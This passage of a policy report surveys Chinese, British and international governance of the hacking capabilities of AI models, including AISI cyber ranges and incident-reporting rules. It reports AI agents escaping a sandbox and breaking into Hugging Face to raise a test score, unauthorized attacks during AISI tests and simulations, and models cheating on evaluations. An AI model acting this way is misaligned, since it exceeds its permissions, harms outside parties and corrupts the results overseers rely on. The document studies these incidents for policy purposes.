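OpenAI's agents behaved in much this way in the Hugging Face breach, and version 3.0 appears to refer to that incident. Its box on unexpected behavior reports that a model trying to improve its test score escaped its isolated environment and broke into real outside systems, but does not name the company. California officials did not consider the breach reportable. The Chinese framework could easily include it, partly because listing a risk does not oblige anyone to report or investigate it.

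Version 3.0 is also more direct about open-source models. It acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the models' safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot fix every copy already in circulation. It criticizes closed models too, because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to check.

The principles in version 3.0 call for research into agreed guidelines on "catastrophic" AI risks but do not define the word by a number of deaths or a sum of money. They also keep the three grading factors from version 2.0. One appendix covers managing the risks of agents, which Wen, the law professor, considers the main new focus.

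In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster's site 央广网, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, said testing should combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical center, said China urgently needed experts to test regularly for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to test the strength of models' guardrails.

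Testing guardrails would help against misuse, because guardrails make a model refuse criminals' requests. But it would not show how much damage the model could do if its guardrails failed. Regulators would need a separate test of hacking ability for that, and this test may be more important than the guardrail test for open-weight models, because users can remove their guardrails.

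## China's cyberspace regulators and their binding rules on AI

China's AI Safety Governance Framework carries no penalties, but the regulators behind it also issue binding rules with penalties. The main rules in force protect computer networks and control the content AI services provide to the public. None of them limits a model's hacking ability. Chinese researchers and a few AI companies have started working on such limits voluntarily.

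### Who issues, drafts and enforces the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues most of the rules. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. Two bodies under it supply technical expertise: TC260, the committee that drafts cybersecurity standards and wrote the governance framework, and CNCERT, the national emergency response center for computer networks. The CAC shares enforcement with provincial cyberspace offices and with the police, who pursue attackers.

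AI companies help write the standards that apply to them. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), as did CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Network-security bodies came to regulate AI partly because China has no general AI law. Caixin Global (2025) reported that work on one had stalled and that legislators had instead added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. How a law of this kind applies depends mainly on whether an attack harmed a network and whether the network's operator had protected it. Nobody has to prove that an AI model contributed to the attack, which is often the hardest point to establish under US frontier AI laws. But the company that built the model has few duties concerning what other people do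 with it.

### The Cybersecurity Law as amended

The Cybersecurity Law dates from 2016, and its first amendments took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for the law to address AI. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, training data and computing power, and encourage the use of AI to defend networks. CADE's *China updates Cybersecurity Law to reinforce AI innovation and regulatory oversight* adds that the amendments strengthen ethical oversight and risk monitoring. Article 20 mostly describes what the state will do and doesn't require developers to test their models.

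The higher fines are more likely to affect companies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) gives these maximums for operators that fail in their duty to protect a network:

| Operator | Old maximum | New maximum | Consequences needed for the new maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 million yuan | 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) | "Especially grave", such as the loss of major functions |
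| Other networks | 100,000 yuan | 2 million yuan (about $286,000) | Grave, such as a large-scale data leak |

If a gang used a chatbot to write ransomware and shut down a badly protected hospital network, the hospital could be fined under these provisions. The chatbot's developer would not be, because its own network was working properly. The developer could be fined if thieves stole its customers' data, or perhaps a model's weights, from servers it had failed to secure.

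The law also prohibits breaking into other people's networks or supplying programs made specifically for that purpose. A general-purpose model would probably not count as such a program, however good it was at hacking.

The amendments widen the law's reach abroad. Previously, foreign attackers were liable only if they targeted critical infrastructure in China and caused grave consequences. Article 77 now covers any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are grave, the authorities can impose sanctions, such as freezing assets.

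### Registration before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, a company must do both before it launches a public chatbot. The measures do not apply to companies or research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an internal prototype.

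Whether a service has to register depends on its possible influence over the public, not on its hacking ability. The requirement covers a weak chatbot with millions of users but might not cover a highly capable hacking agent sold to a few security firms.

One duty in the measures bears directly on criminal misuse. It applies only once a provider discovers that a customer is using its service for illegal activity. The provider must then respond, for example by restricting or closing the account, and must keep records and report the case to the authorities. The duty has no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, so a provider that caught a customer writing ransomware would have to report it. California's SB 53 would require a report only if the harm was catastrophic.

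### The safety standard for generative AI services

The standard that DeepSeek and others helped to draft took effect on November 1, 2025. It is formally only recommended, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because one of its purposes is to support registration. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese developers are competing fiercely.

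Most of the standard's measurable requirements concern content. A provider must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy." At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of the 31 risks the standard lists.

A pass rate works reasonably well for offensive or inaccurate text, where one bad answer usually does limited harm, but it works badly for hacking, because a criminal needs only one answer containing working malware. If an evaluator samples 1,000 answers and finds working malware in 60 of them and no other problems, the model scores 94% and passes, even if all 60 count as failures.

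The rule on refusals has a similar weakness. A model must refuse requests that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and answer everything else. This keeps models from refusing too much, but a model could follow the rule and still write exploits on request, as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

The standard's security requirements mainly protect the AI system itself. Providers must regularly audit their code and development tools for vulnerabilities and check their models for backdoors. The Standardization Administration of China defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, including an API. A developer that only publishes a model's weights arguably does not meet that definition, although anyone could then turn the model into a hacking tool.

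### Reporting cyber incidents

On the same day that the standard took effect, so did the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. They apply to every operator of a network in China. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) describes a broad definition of an incident: harm to a network, system or data that adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a cyberattack, but also human error, faulty equipment or a natural disaster. The measures have four levels of severity:

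| Level | Examples | Report required? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Critical infrastructure completely disrupted for six hours; loss of over 100 million people's data; direct losses above 100 million yuan | Yes |
| Major | Incidents between the levels above and below | Yes |
| Relatively major | Leak of over 1 million people's data | Yes |
| General | Smaller incidents | No |

The examples of the most serious incidents come from Mayer Brown (2025), and the reporting threshold from Morgan Lewis (2025). An operator has four hours to report, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. The rules don't specify when this period begins, but Latham & Watkins thinks it is probably when the operator learns of the incident (*China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*). Illinois gives an AI developer 72 hours, and California gives 15 days.

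At the exchange rate the Library of Congress used, 100 million yuan is about $14 million, so a cyberattack can reach China's highest severity level with about one-seventieth of the damage that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk. But the two rules require different information. Under the Chinese rule, the organization whose network was affected reports what happened there. Its report may not identify the AI model involved, because the victim often will not know. A report from the developer could explain how the model behaved and whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

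### Duties of developers, services and attackers

Taken together, the rules place most of the responsibility on whoever runs a service or a network:

| Who | Main duties or liability | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Few separate duties; must secure its own networks | If it operates a network, as nearly all do |
| Public AI service | Security assessment and registration; stopping and reporting illegal use | Before launch, and when it discovers the use |
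| Operator of an attacked network | Protecting the network and reporting the incident | Reporting starts at the "relatively major" level |
| Attacker | Punishment for breaking in; possible sanctions if abroad | Sanctions require grave consequences |

Most large Chinese developers also run a public chatbot, so the duties of a service apply to them too. For a developer that only publishes weights, the courts may matter more. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion on liability for generative AI, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, not merely that the AI caused harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. A company whose agent attacked someone on its own would therefore probably find it harder to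 avoid liability than one whose customer had directed the attack.

### Whether content comes before capability

These rules arguably put political content and network protection ahead of the danger from capable models, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Registration depends on influence over public opinion, and the generative AI standard measures the proportion of acceptable answers. Both fit Sheehan and Singer's view that the binding rules are mainly about political content.

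The criticism is less fair when applied to ordinary cybercrime. Chinese rules cover a leak of a million people's data and a customer who writes malware, both of which US frontier AI laws generally ignore. Registration also lets officials examine a public service before launch. They could use it to require a test of hacking ability without creating a new licensing system, though the published standard does not include such a test.

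The criticism may also become outdated. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Of the Chinese rules covered here, this proposal is the clearest attempt to regulate hacking ability itself, though it did not come from the CAC.

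*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the draft could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The commerce ministry gave "preventing misuse and abuse" as one of the draft's aims. But the proposal would do little about misuse inside China, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it does not cover access through an API, which lets software use a hosted model. A hacker abroad could still send requests to a model running in China, though the model's provider could monitor them.

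### Red and yellow lines for cyber offense

The most detailed Chinese work on dangerous capabilities comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In July 2025 they published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and separate from TC260's framework. It sets "red lines" and "yellow lines" for cyber offense, among other dangers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that a red line marks an unacceptable risk and a yellow line gives early warning. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its development or release.

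The laboratory then tested models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offense, but newer models scored lower on safety in that area.

An update the following February, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 Chinese and American models. It separately assessed uplift to human attackers, using capture-the-flag challenges, and autonomous attack, using a benchmark expanded to 32 simulated environments. AI agents solved the easier capture-the-flag challenges quickly but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from their own mistakes.

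These agents worked without human help, so their scores are only indirect evidence of uplift. A model that fails a challenge by itself might still help a person who can correct its mistakes. The finding about long planning was also out of date five months later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated corporate network.

The laboratory and Concordia published a second version of their framework in July 2026. Concordia and Z.ai then adapted it for models with published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should treat such a model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because they cannot monitor its users or withdraw it after release. They also recommend that developers test what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after fine-tuning it.

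Suppose a developer restricts a hosted model once it succeeds in six of ten simulated attacks. The developer might restrict an open-weight model at three of ten, tested with its safeguards removed. These numbers are illustrative, since Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment that also considers who might misuse the model and how well society could withstand an attack. This approach is sensible but hard to audit. It is also unclear whose defenses should count, because people in well-defended and poorly defended countries can download the same model.

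Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start but did not make the published model any less capable. Other developers have disclosed less. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for cyber offense, but it did not publish the results.

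### Moonshot's decision to remove cyberattack data

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. The company kept general programming material but removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

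The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without these measures scored 90.5%. The filtering therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model had scored only 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new model was still far better at hacking, probably because much of the skill comes from programming ability.

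Removing training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because fine-tuning cannot simply restore knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable protections for open-weight models, but warn that a user can still supply the missing information while the model is running. An attacker with enough expertise could also train the model on new hacking material. Moonshot's two scores don't show how much of the difference would remain after such training.

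No regulator is known to have required Moonshot's filtering or the red and yellow lines. TC260's 2024 and 2025 frameworks did not list cyberattack material among the training data to remove, so Moonshot went beyond that guidance. The proposed export controls appeared only a week before the model's release and were still open for comment. Moonshot must have filtered the data well before then, although it may have expected the government to act.

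## The United Kingdom, from the 2023 discussion paper to the AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, but its government publishes some of the world's most detailed measurements of how well AI models hack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the models with their developers' consent, and even a very high score does not place a developer under any legal duty.

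### The discussion paper of October 2023

Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. To prepare for it, the UK government released *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed within days of the paper's release, relied instead on a fixed amount of computation. The British definition could do without a number because the paper, which did not represent government policy, imposed no duties.

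On misuse in general, the paper said that frontier AI would "almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers. It described the help that 2023 models gave hackers as limited, because the models often invented facts or gave unhelpful answers. But they already saved skilled attackers time, for example by helping to create viruses that change to avoid detection. The paper predicted that this help would grow and that attacks would become faster and larger.

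The 2023 discussion paper was more tentative on autonomy, stating only that AI systems might come to carry out cyberattacks on their own. It also left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. According to the paper, defense might lag at first because using AI to find and fix flaws could require far more capable models.

These forecasts have held up well. The tentative one about autonomous attacks came true in less than three years, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The paper covered attacks that a person directs and attacks that a model carries out alone, so it lacked the gap that California later wrote into SB 53.

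The paper concluded that more research was needed and noted that the government had little capacity to check models from outside. In a speech the same week, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a new AI Safety Institute and said that Britain would "not rush to regulate," according to NCC Group's *Global AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The government would learn to test models before deciding on legislation.

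### A new name in February 2025

The institute began testing models in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team on criminal misuse of AI, to be run jointly with the Home Office.

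AISI was working on cyber risk before its name changed. Its 2024 posts included tests of hacking ability and a template for arguing that a model has no offensive cyber capability. The change had more effect on its choice of partners and problems. The institute has since published a method for measuring how models assist fraud and cybercrime, and has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defense, on how defenders can use AI. It also kept some of its broader research, including studies of how chatbots persuade and flatter people.

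### Measuring difficulty in expert time

AISI's basic cyber test is a suite of 96 self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the tasks have four levels of difficulty:

- technical non-expert, for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security;
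- apprentice, for people with about one to three years of experience in cybersecurity;
- practitioner, for three to ten years; and
- expert, for more than ten years.

In late 2023, models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later the best ones succeeded at 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing 73% of expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

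The institute also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results to work out a "time horizon," the length of task the model completes with a given chance of success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

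The time horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially. The December report put the doubling time at no more than about eight months. AISI revised its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

The difference in doubling time matters to anyone writing a capability trigger. Suppose a law covers models with a one-hour time horizon, and the best model has a 16-minute horizon. That horizon must double about 1.9 times to reach the threshold, which takes 15 months if the doubling time is eight months, but only nine if it is 4.7. Both periods are shorter than the gap between May 2026, when Illinois lawmakers passed their audit requirement, and 2028, when the first audits are due.

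Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new pace, partly because the test had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more (the longest would take 12), and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

It did so even though AISI, like CAISI, limits how many tokens a model may use, here to 2.5 million per attempt. Without the limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

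The estimates are uncertain, but the rapid growth does not depend on one unusual result. The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Data from the evaluator METR on software tasks, which require related skills, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Complete attacks on simulated networks

Real attacks require many steps in the right order, so AISI also built cyber ranges. One is "The Last Ones," the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. Another, "Cooling Tower," focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

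| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

In its December 2025 report, AISI found that models often passed the first stage of one of its ranges but seldom the second or third. Four months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is only weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

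The newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges. Each version had ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes on The Last Ones could be chance, but the earlier version had not completed Cooling Tower. A law that required only one test, when a developer announced a model, could miss such an improvement.

In July the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, according to AISI. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

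Developers may find it hard to avoid building models that can hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general progress in programming and autonomy, without training specifically for hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this view, since it remained good at hacking after the company removed cyberattack material from its training.

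AISI has also begun testing whether models carry out attacks without authorization. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

### What the ranges leave out

As in the Kimi K3 test, the model starts inside a vulnerable network with no active defenders. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks.

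Even modest defenses could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would have only a 19% chance of completing them all without being stopped (0.95^32). A model that finishes 60% of attacks on an undefended network would then finish about 12% on the defended one. The 5% is invented, and a model that knew it could be caught might behave more carefully.

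AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and live incident response, but the ranges it described in July still had no active defenders.

Other features of the tests distort the scores, some downward and some upward. AISI mostly runs models with simple supporting software, and better software raised one leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The institute also reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it does not have.

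### Forecasts from the National Cyber Security Centre

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In May 2025 it considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. The second forecast looks too cautious after the events of July 2026, although it is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach counts as "advanced".

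More recently, the NCSC has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning does not include a probability.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. One hit the Department for Work and Pensions and forced some of its services offline. The count depends on how officials judge whether AI assisted an attack, which is often hard to prove. In the department's case, the government inferred AI's involvement from the speed and nature of the attack while investigations continued.

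### The promised AI bill and the cyber bill

In July 2024 a new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

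The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend those rules to data centers and companies that manage other organizations' IT. These operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and face larger fines for poor security.

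None of this regulates what a model can do. An AI developer could come under the bill because it runs a large data center, or perhaps because an essential service depends on it as a supplier. It would then have to protect its own systems. The victim of an AI-assisted attack, not the model's developer, would have to report it, as under China's incident rules.

The bill would not clearly have covered the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions either. The government plans an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should apply to government services.

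### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. In September 2026 Burnham said he would use the position to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On November 30 he set out his aims for the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact. It has four "guardrails":

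- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors."

The guardrails do not mention cyberattacks, but all four are relevant to them. The first would apply to a runaway hacking agent, and the last to a criminal who uses a model as a tool. They set no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face could count as an incident. Whether it would is unclear, because the guardrails do not define an incident or specify who would check the developers. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

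Burnham's main concern was loss of control, particularly over AI that improves itself. He cited AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which warned that AI could become too capable for people to oversee. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this, but it said more firmly that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations."

The plan faces serious obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, mentioned American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The British-led G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. At the rate AISI most recently estimated, the cyber time horizon of the best models would double about two and a half times in the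 12 months before the summit.

### Testing by consent

Working without a statute has made AISI fast. It published its first results on Mythos Preview within about two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Since 2023 it has moved from asking chatbots questions to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated networks, without waiting for Parliament to amend a law each time. A law that specified the 2023 tests would now require testing for skills that every leading model has.

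The institute has also gained unusually good access because developers cooperate voluntarily. They let it test models before release and switch off the filters that normally block hacking. A company that only had to comply with a legal demand might give less access.

This access also carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI test took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The agents were connected to the open internet, and the developers' filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm. The institute disclosed the incident and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

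The arrangement's main weakness is that a company can refuse access. Developers decide whether AISI sees a model, which version it sees and how early, and they need not mention an internal prototype. The American government might also object, possibly through the secret framework under Executive Order 14409. AISI can test open-weight models without permission once they are published, but nobody can withdraw them at that point.

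Reliance on companies could also make the institute reluctant to criticize them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. The institute has so far published some unwelcome findings. Its December 2025 report said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the report mostly presented aggregated results and did not set out to compare developers, so a customer could not use it to tell which company's safeguards were weakest.

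Access is also of limited use if nobody can act on the results. Suppose AISI found that an unreleased model completed both ranges in every attempt and that its safeguards failed within minutes. The institute could warn the developer, the NCSC and ministers, but the UK has no frontier AI law that would let the government delay the release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, before AISI had published anything about it.

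Parliament could require developers to give AISI access to their models before release without writing any test or score into the law. The institute could still change its methods, and companies could no longer decline access. Some developers might respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all. Parliament would also have to decide who could act on an alarming result, and that power is harder to design than a duty to provide access.

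## The International AI Safety Report and other shared references

The International AI Safety Report gives governments a common scientific account of AI's cyber dangers, but none of the triggers in the US, Chinese and British rules depends on its findings. Governments also share three other references: promises AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, joint tests by national AI institutes, and a planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these sets a common threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

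### Who writes the report and who backs it

The countries at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, including the United States and China, asked for a shared assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. According to the report's Office of the Chair, the UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) houses the secretariat.

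More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An advisory panel comments on drafts but does not control the text. Its members were nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China nominated a member, but the United States did not.

The January 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries, including the United States, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition. Americans still did much of the work on the 2026 edition. Its writers included researchers at Stanford and MIT. Its reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

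Nominating a panel member is a weak form of support, because a government can back the report without accepting any of its conclusions. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. This probably helps keep China and Britain involved in the same project.

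### The cyber assessment from January 2025 to February 2026

The January 2025 edition judged that AI systems could handle cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored hackers were exploring AI as a way to survey their targets. It said the systems' offensive abilities were improving significantly, but left open whether that improvement would favor attackers or defenders.

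Two short updates followed that autumn. Bengio wrote in the foreword to the first, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) series, that models could now reason step by step and work on their own for longer, which created new challenges for cybersecurity. The second update was about safeguards. Its press release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, said that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

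By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reached a much firmer assessment of real attacks, finding "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups were actively using AI in their operations. This evidence came mainly from incident reports and from AI developers and security firms that track attackers. In one case from November 2025, an attacker used a developer's models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion, and people stepped in only for critical decisions.

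The evidence on capability came from benchmarks and competitions. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, AI systems found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted in real software. The report's executive summary includes the 77% figure but omits that the vulnerabilities were planted, which makes the result sound closer to ordinary security research than it was. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high school hacking competition but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

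The authors were more cautious about how much AI had contributed to the growth in attacks. They gave a separate judgment for each type of threat:

| Threat | Trend between 2024 and 2025 | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained at a high level | Likely |
| Theft of data and credentials | Attempts at credential theft up 23% | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
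| Development of attacks | Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws faster | Some, but probably secondary to other causes |

Recorded attacks can increase for several reasons, including better detection, and threat reports rarely show which one was responsible. The report's most confident judgment is about phishing and deepfakes, which are outside the scope of its cyberattack chapter and included only for comparison. US frontier AI laws mostly don't cover this kind of crime either.

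Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world without human help. They explained that the systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors.

That finding was out of date within months. The International AI Safety Report used evidence published before December 2025. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). A yearly report on this subject will therefore often describe much weaker models than the ones in use.

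Bengio's team created the short updates to deal with this problem, but none seems to have followed the February edition. The closest equivalent is the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. The panel released it on July 1, two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Its scope is much broader, and one of its seven subject areas covers both security and environmental effects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In the press release, Bengio warned that science could not rule out AI causing catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users."

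### The balance between attack and defense

Neither full edition of the International AI Safety Report settled whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. This is hard to determine mainly because the same capabilities are useful to both, so the balance depends largely on who uses them first.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the outcome depends partly on policy, including who gets access to models, what research governments fund and what standards AI tools must meet. They identify one clear disadvantage for defenders, which is that there is no standard way to check whether an AI security tool is reliable. A power company needs to know this before connecting a tool to its systems, while a criminal can try several and keep whichever works. Attackers can also use open-weight models without any developer being able to monitor them.

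These points suggest that attackers may have the advantage at first, as the UK government predicted in a 2023 discussion paper. They also support giving defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and as Executive Order 14409 encourages. But Bengio and colleagues warn against broad restrictions on hacking-related requests, because these could slow defenders while attackers turn to open-weight models.

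### Whether governments use the report

Governments have publicized the report more readily than they have based rules on it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. An Australian Government web page, *International AI safety report 2026*, summarizes the report's findings and names Australia's panel member. Researchers also cite the report. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists it beside the UN panel's report. These forewords, summaries and citations do not affect which models or incidents a law covers.

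The International AI Safety Report is the best available summary of the evidence, but it did not lead Illinois lawmakers to change the cyberattack clause they share with California. The report, published in February (Bengio et al.), described humans and AI working together as the "dominant paradigm" in cyber operations, with people setting the strategy and dividing up the work while AI systems wrote code or identified targets. The clause in California's SB 53 excludes such attacks. Three months after the report came out, the Illinois legislature passed the same clause unchanged. Lawmakers may have kept the wording for other reasons, such as making the two states' laws uniform.

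The report may influence people more than legal texts, since Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, one of its writers, also worked on the EU's Code of Practice.

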